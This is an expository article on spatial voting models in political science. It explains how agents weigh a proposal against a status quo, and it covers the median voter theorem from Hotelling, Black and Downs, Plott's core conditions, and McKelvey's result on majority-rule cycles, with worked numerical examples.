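# Spatial voting against a status quo: when agents accept proposals closer to a rival's position than to their own

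## How an agent judges a proposal against the status quo

The spatial model of voting represents every possible policy as a point on a line, on a plane or in a space of more dimensions, usually with one dimension for each issue in dispute. Each voter also has a point, which is the policy they would choose if nobody else had a say, and they prefer policies closer to it. Political scientists and economists apply the model to committees, legislatures, courts and mass elections. Some use it to prove theorems about what majorities can do, and others to estimate politicians' positions from their voting records.

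Much of this work concerns decisions in which someone proposes a change and the group either adopts it or keeps the existing policy. Each voter compares how far the proposal and the existing policy are from their own position. Opponents' positions don't affect this comparison, so a voter may accept a proposal that gives an opponent nearly everything the opponent wants, as long as the existing policy is even farther from the voter's own position.

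### The acceptance rule

Agents here are whoever holds a vote: legislators, committee members, parties, citizens. An agent's *ideal point*, x, is the policy the agent likes best. A survey of the mathematics, *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), credits the term to Bennett and Hays, who used it in 1960. The *status quo*, q, is the policy that stays in force if the vote fails, and the *proposal*, p, is the policy that the group votes on. With d(x, p) for the distance between x and p, the acceptance rule is:

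accept p if and only if d(x, p) < d(x, q)

The inequality is strict, so an agent who finds the two options equally distant keeps the status quo. Elkind, Grossi and colleagues (2020) adopt this convention in *United for Change*, a study of how coalitions form around proposals. A recent method for estimating legislators' positions, *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma identity* (2026), instead has legislators vote yea when they are indifferent. The choice makes little difference. That method adds a continuous random error to each legislator's evaluation, so an exact tie has zero probability. Without such errors, indifference matters for drawing the boundaries of sets but is otherwise rare, as Miller (2014) points out in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*.

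Unless otherwise stated, distance means straight-line distance, and agents who judge by it have *Euclidean preferences*. This is a stronger assumption than the economist Duncan Black needed when he founded the formal theory in the 1940s. He required only "single-peaked" preferences, which means that an agent prefers the nearer of two policies on the same side of its ideal point. An agent whose ideal point is 3 on a line therefore prefers 5 to 8. Single-peakedness doesn't determine whether the agent prefers 5 or 0, which lie on opposite sides of 3, so two agents with the same ideal point might disagree. With Euclidean preferences, both would choose 5, because it is closer to 3 and equal distances to the left and right count equally. *Parapolitics and Roll-Call Voting in Colombia* (2025), a study of Colombian legislators, lists this symmetry among the model's implicit conditions, along with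 the condition that only distance matters.

### A ball and a dividing line

An agent with ideal point x accepts every proposal closer to x than the status quo q is. These proposals form the agent's *acceptance set*, a ball centred on x with q on its surface. On a line, the ball is an interval from q through x to a point equally far beyond, at 2x − q, which Miller calls the reflection of q through the ideal point. An agent at 3 who faces a status quo of 10 accepts anything between −4 and 10. On a plane, the acceptance set is the inside of a circle.

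The radius of the acceptance set is the distance from x to q, so an agent accepts more proposals when the status quo is farther from its ideal point. Direction doesn't matter, so a status quo 10 units north of the ideal point gives the same acceptance set as one 10 units south.

Now hold the proposal fixed and ask which agents would accept it. Squaring both sides of the rule gives

|x − p|² < |x − q|²

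and multiplying out gives

|x|² − 2p·x + |p|² < |x|² − 2q·x + |q|²

where p·x is the dot product: multiply the two points coordinate by coordinate and add up. The term |x|² appears on both sides and cancels. What remains is a linear test:

2(p − q)·x > |p|² − |q|²

The right-hand side depends only on the two policies. The left-hand side grows as x moves in the direction from q to p. The two sides are equal at points equally far from p and q. On a plane, these points form the perpendicular bisector of the segment from p to q, and an agent accepts only if it is on p's side of that line. On a single dimension, the boundary is a cut point halfway between the two policies. If p is 4 and q is 10, agents below 7 accept.

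Students of legislatures use this second picture most, because they see the votes and have to infer the ideal points. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, derive the same linear expression and add a random error to get the probability of a yea vote. Poole (2000), in *The Geometry of Multidimensional Quadratic Utility*, calls the divider a cutting plane and shows how much a long record can reveal. If legislators vote without error, each vote places a legislator on one side of a line. Five hundred votes can cut a plane into as many as 125,251 regions, most of them tiny, and the full voting record identifies which region the legislator is in. The votes can't fix the position or orientation of the whole map, because shifting or rotating all the ideal points and policies together leaves every vote the same.

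### Two rivals and a bad status quo

Suppose a town must decide how much to spend on roads (the horizontal axis) and how much to borrow (the vertical axis), both in millions. Agent A wants neither, so A's ideal point is (0,0). A's rival B wants to spend 6 million on roads and borrow nothing, so B's ideal point is (6,0). The town currently spends nothing on roads and borrows 10 million, so the status quo is (0,10).

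Someone proposes (5,0), which is 5 units from A and 1 unit from B, so B gets most of what B wants on the issue that divides them. A still accepts because the status quo is 10 units away. The linear test gives the same result. With A at the origin, the left-hand side is 0, which is greater than the right-hand side, 25 − 100 = −75. A would even accept B's ideal point, (6,0), which is 6 units away.

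If the status quo moves to (0,4) while the agents and proposals stay where they were, A's circle has a radius of 4. A now rejects both proposals because the fallback has improved.

| Status quo | Proposal | A's distance to proposal / status quo | A's vote | B's distance to proposal / status quo | B's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,10) | (5,0) | 5 / 10 | accept | 1 / 11.7 | accept |
| (0,10) | (6,0), B's ideal | 6 / 10 | accept | 0 / 11.7 | accept |
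| (0,10) | (0,0), A's ideal | 0 / 10 | accept | 6 / 11.7 | accept |
| (0,4) | (5,0) | 5 / 4 | reject | 1 / 7.2 | accept |
| (0,4) | (6,0), B's ideal | 6 / 4 | reject | 0 / 7.2 | accept |
| (0,4) | (0,0), A's ideal | 0 / 4 | accept | 6 / 7.2 | accept |

If p is B's ideal point, the rule implies that A accepts it exactly when B is nearer to A than the status quo is. The condition need not hold in both directions. With the status quo at (0,4), B would accept A's ideal point but A would refuse B's, because B is farther from the status quo than A is.

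A weaker condition is enough for A to accept some proposals closer to B than to A. The status quo only has to be moderately bad for A, more than half as far from A as B is, because A's circle then reaches past the midpoint between A and B. With the status quo at (0,4), the circle's radius is 4 and the midpoint is 3 from A, so A would accept (3.9, 0), which is 3.9 from A and only 2.1 from B.

### From one vote to an outcome

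Whether a proposal passes depends on how many agents accept it and on the voting rule. The *win set* of a status quo is the set of proposals that would defeat it under that rule. The *core* is the set of policies that no proposal can defeat, so each has an empty win set.

The teaching slides *Introduction to spatial modeling* describe how to find a win set under majority rule by identifying the proposals that all members of each possible majority accept, then combining those areas. Suppose the town has a third agent, C, at (0,12), who wants even more borrowing than the town has now. With the status quo at (0,10), C's circle has a radius of only 2. A and B share a large lens-shaped area of acceptable proposals that includes (5,0), so that proposal passes by two votes to one. B and C share a sliver near the status quo, which includes (1, 10.4), a proposal that gives B a few roads and C a little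 extra borrowing. A and C share no acceptable proposals, because the status quo lies on the straight line between them and their circles touch only there.

Under unanimity, the same status quo, (0,10), therefore belongs to the core, because no proposal can please both A and C. Miller states that, in general, a more demanding voting rule shrinks win sets and enlarges the core, while a less demanding one enlarges win sets and shrinks the core, sometimes until it is empty. On one dimension with an odd number of voters, the core under majority rule is a single point, the median voter's ideal point.

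All of this assumes *sincere voting*, meaning that agents vote for whichever of the two current options they prefer, without regard to later votes. An agent gains nothing by voting otherwise if the vote on p is final, but may gain if more votes will follow. Suppose A expects that the defeat of (5,0) would lead to a vote on (1,0), which B would also accept. A strategic A might then vote against (5,0), while a sincere A would accept it. *Agendas and Sincerity*, a reply in a dispute among voting theorists, argues that one standard definition of sincere voting fails under some agendas that do not pit single alternatives against each other in pairs. That definition requires the theorist to name the alternative that each vote is ostensibly about, and there is sometimes no principled way to do so. This problem does not arise in a single vote on p against q.

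### What the rule leaves out

An agent's vote shows which position it prefers, but not how strongly. In *Spatial Models, Cognitive Metrics, and Majority Rule Equilibria*, Humphreys and Laver (2009) separate the measure of distance from the "loss function", which turns distance into dissatisfaction. Dissatisfaction may grow in proportion to distance, with its square, or in some other way, but the votes are the same as long as it always grows with distance. An agent who gains slightly and an agent who avoids a large loss each cast one vote. Intensity does affect votes once a model includes errors. Poole notes that legislators make fewer mistakes when two outcomes are far apart, because the outcomes are easier to distinguish.

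The agent also ignores other possible proposals. A accepts (5,0) even though (1,0) would suit A far better and B would accept it too, so the outcome depends heavily on who decides what comes to a vote. Elkind and colleagues deliberately build on this feature. Their agents use distance only to separate acceptable proposals from unacceptable ones, not to rank them. An agent may back a less attractive acceptable proposal because it has more supporters.

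The rule also takes no account of who made the offer. If A would rather keep a bad status quo than hand B a victory, the rule gets A's vote wrong. It can also fail for an agent who follows a party leader or trades a vote on roads for a vote on schools. Clinton and colleagues treat such influences as extensions of the basic model. Vote trading, for example, could be represented by making one legislator's utility depend on another's utility or vote, but this means adding a term that the plain rule does not contain. Whether real voters use the status quo in this way is a separate and much-contested question.

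The acceptance rule also differs from approval voting, though readers may confuse the two, partly because Elkind and colleagues say that an agent "approves" a proposal it prefers to the status quo. Approval voting is a ballot format in which each voter marks as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most marks wins. Voters set their own threshold for approval instead of having it fixed by a status quo, which need not exist. If there is one, a voter could mark everything better than it, but could just as legitimately mark only a favourite.

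### Other ways of measuring distance

The rule does not require straight-line distance. *Euclidean Ideal Point Estimation From Roll-Call Data via Distance-Based Bipartite Network Models* (2025) lists the conditions that a measure of distance must meet. The distance between two positions must be the same in both directions, a detour through a third position can never be shorter than the direct route, and the distance is zero only between a position and itself. Under any such measure, A still accepts B's ideal point exactly when it is nearer to A's ideal point than the status quo is. However, the acceptance set changes shape, and the dividing line is often no longer straight.

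The mildest change is to weight the issues. If A cares more about borrowing than about roads, A's acceptance set becomes an ellipse. With the status quo at (0,4), A rejected the proposal (5,0). If squared differences on borrowing count double, the squared distance to the status quo rises from 16 to 32 while the squared distance to the proposal stays at 25, so A now accepts. When all agents share the same weights, rescaling the axes turns the ellipses back into circles and the same geometry applies, but if their weights differ, a single line may no longer separate those who accept from those who refuse.

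Issues may also interact, so that what an agent wants on one depends on what happens on the other. For example, A might tolerate road spending if the town borrows nothing but resent it otherwise. *Multidimensional Spatial Voting with Non-separable Preferences* (2017) argues that most models rule this out, which is too restrictive for mass elections. It offers a statistical method for estimating the strength and direction of the interaction from people's votes.

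A more thorough change is to measure distance by adding up the differences on each issue. This is called city-block or Manhattan distance, and it can reverse a vote even if nobody's ideal point changes. If the status quo is again at (0,10) and the proposal is (6,6), the proposal is about 8.5 units from A in a straight line, so A accepts it. By city blocks it is 6 + 6 = 12 units away, against 10 for the status quo, so A refuses. City-block distance counts the difference on each issue in full, whereas straight-line distance is less than the sum when a proposal differs from A's ideal on both issues. A's acceptance set becomes a diamond with its corners on the axes. A's earlier decision on (5,0) does not change, because that proposal and the status quo each differ from A's ideal on only one issue.

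The evidence somewhat favours the view that people use city-block distance. Humphreys and Laver report that cognitive scientists find this measure best fits judgments of similarity when people perceive each dimension independently. Westholm reached a similar result with Norwegian survey respondents' ratings of parties, and Grynaviski and Corrigan did so with attitudes to American presidential candidates. Judgments of parties and candidates are indirect evidence about votes on a proposal against a status quo, and Humphreys and Laver call the choice of measure an open question. Rivero (2011), in *Integrality and Separability in Multidimensional Voting Models*, estimates the measure using a model of Spanish regional elections that separates it from the weight voters give to ideology and to nationalism.

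All these measures assume that an issue has a scale with known spacing, which is doubtful when the data are answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree". *Hidden Distances* (2026), a study of the online tools that match voters with parties, assumed the same spacing between answers for every voter and every issue. The paper calls this a strong assumption and says it is very plausible that voters differ. Yes-or-no questions avoid the problem because the distance between two positions can be measured as the number of issues on which they disagree, called the Hamming distance. An agent who disagrees with the status quo on three issues accepts any package that they disagree with on two or fewer.

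With enough dimensions, the choice of distance measure doesn't affect which preferences a spatial model can represent. Zeitlin and Coupette (2025) prove in *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms* that any collection of rankings by n voters over m alternatives fits into a space with n or m − 1 dimensions, whichever is fewer. Their proof covers straight-line distance, city-block distance and a family of measures that includes both. A model with that many dimensions can fit any preferences, so it predicts nothing about them. The model makes predictions only when it has few dimensions, and then the choice of measure does matter. *Euclidean preferences in the plane under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms* (2022) gives a set of rankings over just four candidates that fits on a plane with city-block distance but not with straight-line distance.

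## 1929 to 1957: Hotelling, Black, Downs and the median voter

The spatial model began with a single dimension, where its prediction is simplest: majority voting leads to the median member's ideal point. Three authors developed it over about thirty years. Harold Hotelling, an economist, modeled competing shops on a street and noted that political parties behave similarly. Duncan Black placed a committee's motions on a line and proved a theorem about them. Anthony Downs, writing about elections, combined Hotelling's line with voters like Black's. Textbooks often treat the three as one model, although the status quo plays a different role in each.

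### Shops on a street

Hotelling's *Stability in Competition* (1929) imagined two shops on a street with buyers spread evenly along it. The shops sell the same product, which costs nothing to make. Every buyer takes one unit whatever the price, from the shop where the price plus the cost of carrying it home is lower. On a street 35 units long, with one shop 4 units from the left end, the other 1 unit from the right end, and a carriage cost of 1 per unit of distance, the shops settle on prices of 36 and 34. The left shop serves 18 units of the street and the right shop 17.

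If the right-hand shop moves towards its rival, it keeps the customers behind it and gains some of those in between. By Hotelling's formula, moving from 1 unit to 4 units from its end of the street raises its profit from 578 to 612.5, and in general its profit rises as it gets closer. The shops therefore crowd together, and some customers carry their goods more than half the length of the street, whereas two well-placed shops would keep every trip within a quarter of that length.

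Hotelling thought American politics showed the same tendency. The Democrats had once opposed protective tariffs but had drifted to a position almost identical to the Republicans'. They could do this because free-traders would still prefer them to the Republicans. In an invented example, a free-trader wants no tariff, the Republicans offer 50 percent and the Democrats offer 45. The free-trader votes Democratic, although the Democratic platform is 45 points from their own position and only 5 from the Republicans'. An agent following the acceptance rule chooses in the same way, but compares the proposal with the status quo instead of a rival platform. Hotelling's buyers must buy from one of the sellers, and the voters can keep the existing tariff only if one of the parties offers it.

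d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979), in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"*, stated that Hotelling's derivation of the principle that sellers converge is invalid. The problem is that when two shops are very close together, either can take all of the other's trade with a tiny price cut. Hotelling had noticed this danger but treated it as a minor qualification. Parties don't charge prices, so this problem doesn't apply to the political version of the model.

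### Motions before a committee

Black worked out his theorem while on fire watch during the Second World War, as part of a plan for a "pure science of politics". Black (1948), in *On the Rationale of Group Decision-making*, starts with a committee and a list of motions already put forward, and deliberately leaves out where the motions came from. Each member ranks the motions, the committee puts every motion against every other, and members vote according to their rankings. Black asked which motion, if any, could get a majority over each of the rest.

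The answer depends on whether the members have *single-peaked* preferences, meaning that each member prefers the nearer of any two policies on the same side of their ideal point. The name comes from graphing a member's degree of preference against the policies, which gives a curve that rises to one peak and then falls.

Single-peakedness is demanding because the same ordering of the policies must give every member's preference curve one peak. Suppose a committee must choose between no war, a limited war and an all-out war, placed in that order. A member who wants to fight all-out or not at all ranks the limited war last, so their curve has a peak at each end. Moving the limited war to one end would give that member a single peak, but any member who ranks the new middle option last would then have two. Black expected single-peaked curves on questions with a natural numerical scale, such as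 the school-leaving age. Vlek (2009), in the lecture slides *Duncan Black*, asks how well the idea applies to candidates, who have no such scale.

Black's theorem is that, when an odd number of members have single-peaked preferences over the same line and vote sincerely by simple majority, the median voter's ideal point defeats every other policy. The proof only requires counting:

1. Number the members from left to right by ideal point, from 1 to 2k + 1. The median voter is member k + 1, with k members on each side. Call this member's ideal point m.
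2. Take any policy y to the left of m. The median voter and the k members numbered above them all have ideal points at m or farther right.
3. For each of these k + 1 members, m either is the ideal point or lies between y and the ideal point. By single-peakedness, each of them prefers m to y.
4. Since k + 1 is more than half of 2k + 1, m defeats y.
5. If y is to the right of m, the median voter and the k members numbered below them form the majority, by the same argument.

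A majority prefers m to every other policy, so the core is m alone. A policy that wins every such paired comparison is usually called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician. Grofman's definition of the term, in *Some notes on voting schemes and the will of the majority*, includes sincerity, meaning that members must not deviate from their true preferences.

With a fixed list of motions, the winner under Black's theorem is the median of the members' favourites *on that list*. The committee can't adopt the median voter's ideal policy if nobody proposes it. The status quo can be one of the motions, competing on the same terms as the others. Many committees instead vote on amendments first and then put the survivor against the status quo. Under Black's assumptions this makes no difference as long as m is on the list, because m wins every vote it is in.

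An even number of members can produce a tie between the two middle positions, which Black would have the chair settle.

### The Euclidean version

Black's theorem covers only contests in which one side is m. In many votes on a proposal against a status quo, neither policy is m. If preferences are Euclidean and the number of members is odd, p defeats q exactly when the median voter accepts p. Miller derives this from a more general result about voting rules, but a proof using the cut point between the two policies is shorter.

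Suppose p is to the left of q, and let c be the cut point, so members accept p if their ideal points are to the left of c. If the median voter accepts, then m < c, and the k members numbered below the median voter are also to the left of c, so at least k + 1 members accept and p passes. If the median voter refuses, then m ≥ c, and the k members numbered above the median voter are also at c or to its right, so at least k + 1 members refuse and p fails. When p is to the right of q, the same argument holds with left and right swapped.

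The win set of q is therefore the median voter's acceptance set, the interval between q and its reflection, 2m − q. The majority ranks all policies by their distance from m, as the median voter does, so majority preferences cannot cycle. The other members affect the result only by determining who the median voter is, so a member on the far right could move even farther right without changing the result of any vote.

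### Five members and a status quo of 7

Suppose a committee's members have ideal points at 1, 3, 4, 8 and 9, and the status quo is 7. The median is 4, and the reflection of 7 through 4 is 1, so any proposal strictly between 1 and 7 passes. A proposal at exactly 1 fails because the median voter is indifferent and so keeps the status quo.

Suppose someone proposes 2. The cut point is 4.5, so the proposal passes by three votes to two:

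| Member's ideal point | Distance to proposal at 2 | Distance to status quo at 7 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | accept |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | accept |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | accept |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | reject |
| 9 | 7 | 2 | reject |

The member at 4 accepts a proposal that is closer to other members' ideal points than to their own. It is 2 units from their ideal point but only 1 unit from those of the members at 1 and 3. The members at 1 and 3 are equally close to the proposal, so neither accepts something that suits another member better.

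A proposal of 6.5 is 1.5 units from the member at 8 and 5.5 units from the member at 1, yet the member at 1 accepts it and the member at 8 refuses. All three members who vote for it are accepting something closer to the ideal point of the member at 8 than to their own. They do so because the status quo of 7 is even further from them, while the member at 8 would lose half a unit by the change.

The same committee shows why the Euclidean result requires more than single-peaked preferences. Suppose the member at 3 prefers 7 to any position below 3. This member's preferences can still be single-peaked, because 2 and 7 lie on opposite sides of 3. The proposal at 2 would now lose by three votes to two, even though the median voter accepts it. Black's theorem still holds, since 4 defeats both 2 and 7.

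### Why the status quo stops mattering

Suppose anyone can now make a further proposal, and the winner of each vote becomes the next status quo. After the proposal at 2 passes, the win set runs from 2 to 6. The member at 8 can then propose 5.5, which passes with the votes of the members at 4, 8 and 9. The win set shrinks to between 2.5 and 5.5. The policy jumps from one side of 4 to the other, but each winner is closer to 4 than the policy it replaced.

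The committee ends up at 4 because the median voter has every reason to propose it, and a majority will accept it from any other starting point. Getting closer each time wouldn't guarantee this, since the steps could keep shrinking and stall short of 4. Once the committee adopts 4, it stays there, and it would have finished in the same place had it begun at 0 or 100 instead of 7. The status quo affects which proposals can pass along the way and how much the members gain or lose, but not the final policy.

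This conclusion leans on several assumptions. The policies must lie on one dimension, and the number of members must be odd. If the member at 9 leaves, the remaining four have middle ideal points at 3 and 4, and a status quo of 3.5 survives because no proposal can get three votes. (Rules that demand more than a simple majority, which Black also studied, protect a wider range of policies.)

Everyone must also be able to make proposals, and voting must continue until no further proposal can pass. If the member at 1 could make a single final proposal against 7, they would choose something just above 1, and it would pass. *Political resource allocation, controlled agendas, and the status quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) examines this kind of control, under which the status quo matters a great deal.

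Finally, members must vote sincerely, which they may not do if they expect further votes. Under Black's own procedure, however, Vlek reports that no member or group can get a motion they like better adopted by voting insincerely. Any group that prefers another motion to m is a minority, and its members already vote for that motion when it meets m. Changing their other votes might prevent m from beating every other motion, but it can't make the motion they prefer beat m.

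### From committees to parties

Downs (1957) brought the two lines of work together in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*. He assumes that parties seek office only for the income, prestige and power it brings, and that they choose policies to win votes. Because keeping track of every policy takes a lot of effort, many voters judge parties by their general ideology instead. Downs then places the ideologies on a left–right scale from 0 to 100, borrowed from Hotelling, and assumes that voters have single-peaked preferences.

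If everyone votes and judges platforms by distance, the Euclidean result applies directly to two parties, with the rival's platform in place of q. If the five committee members are the electorate, any platform between 1 and 7 beats a party at 7, but no platform beats a party at 4, so both parties end up at 4. Hindmoor notes in *Anthony Downs and the Spatial Theory of Party Competition* that the median voter theorem is routinely linked to Downs, and people usually mean this argument.

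Downs expected parties to converge only under certain conditions. Extremists may stay at home when their party moves towards its rival, because they no longer see much difference between the two. Parties starting at 25 and 75 therefore meet at 50 only if enough voters are in the middle to make up for those they lose at the ends. If the voters form two large groups near the ends, the parties move apart. Hotelling had found that shops also have a reason to keep some distance from their rivals when distant customers buy less as the delivered price rises. Even without abstention, convergence requires many conditions, including a single election round, one constituency and voters who know where the candidates stand. Grofman (2004), in *Downs and Two-Party Convergence*, judges that the parties are likely to move at least somewhat apart if almost any of these conditions fails.

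The status quo is harder to locate in Downs than in Black, because Downs's voter does consider it. The book version, *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), argues that a rational voter must do more than compare platforms, since no party can do everything it promises. The voter starts from the governing party's record. U(A) is the benefit the voter received from government during the term now ending, and U(B) is the benefit they think the opposition would have provided in the same term. The difference, U(A) − U(B), is the "current party differential". The voter adjusts it for trends, for example by discounting early blunders by a government that has since improved, and uses the result to predict which party will do better next term. The voter chooses the government if the result is positive and the opposition if it is negative, and usually stays at home if it is zero.

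So voters treat current policy as evidence about the governing party, not as a separate option on the ballot. They will keep a government with a poor record if they think the opposition would have done worse. For example, if a voter received 20 units of benefit and thinks the opposition would have delivered 10, they vote for the government, just as they would if the figures were 90 and 80.

Downs makes an exception for voters who see no difference between the parties' platforms and current policies. These voters compare what the government gave them with what an ideal government would have given them, and judge the result by the standard of past governments. A voter who rates the government badly votes for the opposition without knowing what it will change, reasoning that almost any change is likely to be an improvement.

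## 1951 to 1979: Why majority rule loses its resting point when there are several issues

On a single dimension with an odd number of voters, no proposal can defeat the median voter's ideal point. Adding a second issue usually means that every policy can be defeated by some other. Over almost thirty years, theorists established how rarely an undefeated policy exists with two issues, and how far a series of majority votes can move the policy when there isn't one.

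### Three voters and two issues

Black returned to the problem with R. A. Newing in the monograph *Committee Decisions with Complementary Valuation* (1951). Their main result concerns three committee members and two issues. Any two members make a majority, so a status quo survives only if no two members' acceptance sets overlap.

With Euclidean preferences, this condition is very hard to meet. Two acceptance circles avoid overlapping only if the status quo lies on the straight line between the two ideal points, where the circles touch from opposite sides, or if it is one voter's ideal point, where that voter's circle shrinks to nothing. All three pairs can meet this condition at once only if the three ideal points lie on one straight line and the status quo is the middle point, so the three voters have a core only if their disagreement is one-dimensional.

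Suppose the town's two axes now measure changes from last year's road spending and borrowing, in millions. A wants no change, so A's ideal point is (0,0). B wants to spend 6 million more on roads, (6,0), and C wants to borrow 6 million more, (0,6). The status quo is (2,2). A and B would both accept less borrowing, such as (2,1). A and C would both accept less road spending, such as (1,2). B and C would both accept more of each, such as (3,3). On a line, a status quo can lose only to proposals on one side of it, but here each pair forms a majority for moving it in a different direction.

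### Plott's symmetry condition

The economist Charles Plott extended the analysis to larger groups in *A Notion of Equilibrium and Its Possibility under Majority Rule* (1967). If the number of voters is odd, preferences are Euclidean and no two voters share an ideal point, a policy x is in the core exactly when:

- x is one voter's ideal point, and
- the other voters form pairs, with x on the straight line between the two ideal points in each pair.

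Plott's own version covers more general preferences, and Miller notes that Black and Newing had anticipated it.

Suppose five voters have ideal points at (2,2), (0,0), (5,5), (0,3) and (6,0). The point (2,2) lies between (0,0) and (5,5), and also between (0,3) and (6,0), so it is in the core. The voters in each pair don't have to be equally far from (2,2). If the voter at (6,0) moved out to (10,−2), along the same line, (2,2) would still be undefeated. But if that voter moved to (6,1) instead, (2,2) would no longer lie between that voter and the one at (0,3), and (2.1, 2.3) would defeat it with the votes of those at (0,3), (5,5) and (6,1).

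*Median lines* provide a test that doesn't require finding the pairs. A median line has no more than half of the ideal points on either side. With an odd number of voters and Euclidean preferences, a policy is undefeated if and only if every median line passes through it.

Suppose a median line misses x. Let f be the point on the line closest to x. Every voter on the line or beyond it is closer to f than to x, and these voters are a majority because fewer than half can be on x's side. So f defeats x. Conversely, suppose some proposal p defeats x. A majority of ideal points lies on p's side of the perpendicular bisector between x and p. The median line parallel to that bisector must also lie on p's side, so it misses x.

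In the three-voter town, the sides of the triangle joining A, B and C are all median lines. They have no point in common, so the core is empty.

### When the majority ranks policies like a single voter

The core concerns only whether a policy can survive every challenge. Davis, DeGroot and Hinich (1972), in *Social Preference Orderings and Majority Rule*, asked when the majority's preferences are transitive, that is, when p defeating q and q defeating s implies that p defeats s. As Miller states their result, for an odd number of voters with Euclidean preferences, the majority's preferences are transitive if and only if Plott's symmetry holds. The majority then prefers the one of two policies that is closer to the central voter.

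One half of the proof uses only the acceptance rule and counting. If the central voter is closer to p than to q, that voter is on p's side of the dividing line. At least one voter in each pair must also be on p's side, because the central voter is between the two and could not be on p's side if both were on q's side or on the line itself. The central voter and one member of every pair make a majority, so p defeats q.

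This extends the one-dimensional result from the 1940s. The median voter on a line always satisfies the condition, since equal numbers of voters lie on each side and can form pairs across the middle.

### Why the symmetry almost never holds

A line has only two directions, but on a plane a direction is an angle that can take any value. If x is one voter's ideal point, then for x to be a resting point, each of the other voters needs a partner in exactly the opposite direction from x. Five voters need two such matches, and 101 voters need fifty. In three dimensions, each match involves two angles instead of one. If the ideal points are scattered at random, without clumping at particular points or along particular lines, the probability of even one exact match is zero.

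Kramer (1973), in *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule*, pointed out that earlier work had mostly dealt with finite lists of alternatives, whereas many economic choices involve a continuous space of several dimensions. Kramer judged that in such a space, the known conditions for avoiding cycles were probably not much weaker than requiring everyone to agree.

A huge electorate doesn't remove the difficulty either. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, replaced the list of voters with a continuous distribution. Their condition for an equilibrium at x is that, for every cone with its tip at x, as many voters want to move policy into that cone as into the opposite one. A perfectly round distribution of ideal points meets this condition, but one with a slight bulge in one direction generally doesn't.

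Miller credits Enelow and Hinich (1983) with an important exception. If several voters share the ideal point x, the others no longer need exact partners for x to be in the core. It is enough that fewer than half of all ideal points lie on either side of every line through x. Suppose two more voters join A, B and C, both with the ideal point (2,2). They refuse every change from (2,2), so a proposal needs all of A, B and C to pass. Because (2,2) is inside their triangle, no proposal is closer to all three. This would still hold if the ideal points of A, B and C shifted slightly. The claim that a core almost never exists therefore depends on voters having separate ideal points, which is more plausible for independent individuals than for disciplined party blocs.

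### Three votes to an outcome that nobody wants

Suppose the town again has only A, B and C, the status quo is (2,2), and the winner of each vote becomes the next status quo. They vote on three proposals in turn. The table gives each voter's distance from the policy before and after each change.

| Change | A at (0,0) | B at (6,0) | C at (0,6) | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2) to (2,−1.9) | 2.83 → 2.76 | 4.47 → 4.43 | 4.47 → 8.15 | A and B |
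| (2,−1.9) to (7.8,3.9) | 2.76 → 8.72 | 4.43 → 4.30 | 8.15 → 8.08 | B and C |
| (7.8,3.9) to (−7.7,3.9) | 8.72 → 8.63 | 4.30 → 14.24 | 8.08 → 7.98 | A and C |
| Whole chain: (2,2) to (−7.7,3.9) | 2.83 → 8.63 | 4.47 → 14.24 | 4.47 → 7.98 | nobody |

Every proposal passes by two votes to one, yet the final policy is farther from all three voters than the original was. Economists call the final policy *Pareto-dominated*, because some alternative is better for at least one voter and worse for none. A fourth vote, to return to (2,2), would pass unanimously and complete a cycle.

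Each voter supports two changes and opposes one. The gains are never more than 0.13 units, while the losses range from 3.7 to almost 10. Because votes don't measure how much each voter gains or loses, two voters with slight gains can always outvote one with a large loss.

The chain also depends on voters comparing each proposal only with the current status quo. After the first vote, the status quo is (2,−1.9), and voters no longer consider (2,2). C then votes for (7.8,3.9) because it is closer to C than (2,−1.9), although it is much farther away than (2,2) was. C accepts this policy even though it is far closer to B, a rival, because the first vote made the status quo so bad for C. In the third vote, A likewise accepts a policy that is closer to C than to A.

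If the voters compared every proposal with the original status quo, (2,2), the chain would stop at its second step. C would refuse (7.8,3.9) because it is 8.08 units from C's ideal point, while (2,2) is 4.47 units away. A would refuse it too.

Sincere voters also don't look ahead. Rubinstein (1980), in *Stability of Decision Systems under Majority Rule*, considers more cautious voters, who refuse an improvement if a majority could then replace it with something worse for them than the original policy. If A reasoned this way, A would reject (2,−1.9).

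Whoever chooses the proposals can benefit from the chain. At the original status quo of (2,2), a proposal to adopt A's ideal point would lose, because B and C are each 6 units from it and only 4.47 from the status quo. Once the status quo has moved to (−7.7,3.9), the same proposal passes unanimously. B's and C's ideal points would also have lost at the start, but either could pass at the end. A single proposer who wanted any of these three outcomes could therefore get it by first leading the voters to a worse point.

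### McKelvey's theorems

The town's chain is an example of a much more general result, which McKelvey (1976) proved in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* for voters with Euclidean preferences over a space of two or more dimensions. If the core is empty, then for any two policies x and y, a finite chain of policies leads from x to y, with each policy defeating the one before it by majority vote. The chain exists even if every voter prefers x to y.

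Miller explains the theorem by repeatedly reflecting policies across median lines. The *reflection* of a policy across a line is its mirror image on the other side. The version below is for an odd number of voters on a plane.

With an odd number of voters, there is exactly one median line in each direction, so no two are parallel. If the core is empty, the median lines don't all meet at one point, so some three of them form a triangle. Let c and r be the centre and radius of the largest circle that fits inside this triangle.

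1. Take the current policy x. At least one of the three lines has x and c on the same side, with x at least r away from it.
2. Reflect x across that line to get x′. A majority accepts any proposal on the segment between x and x′, however close to x′. The dividing line for such a proposal falls on x's side of the median line, so everyone on the median line or beyond it votes in favour.
3. Since c is on x's side, x′ is farther from c than x is. The squared distance from c increases by four times the product of x's distance and c's distance from the line, which is at least 4r². A proposal just short of x′ adds almost as much.
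4. Repeat these steps. Because the squared distance grows by nearly 4r² or more each time, the policy eventually gets farther from every voter than the target y is. Propose y, and everyone accepts.

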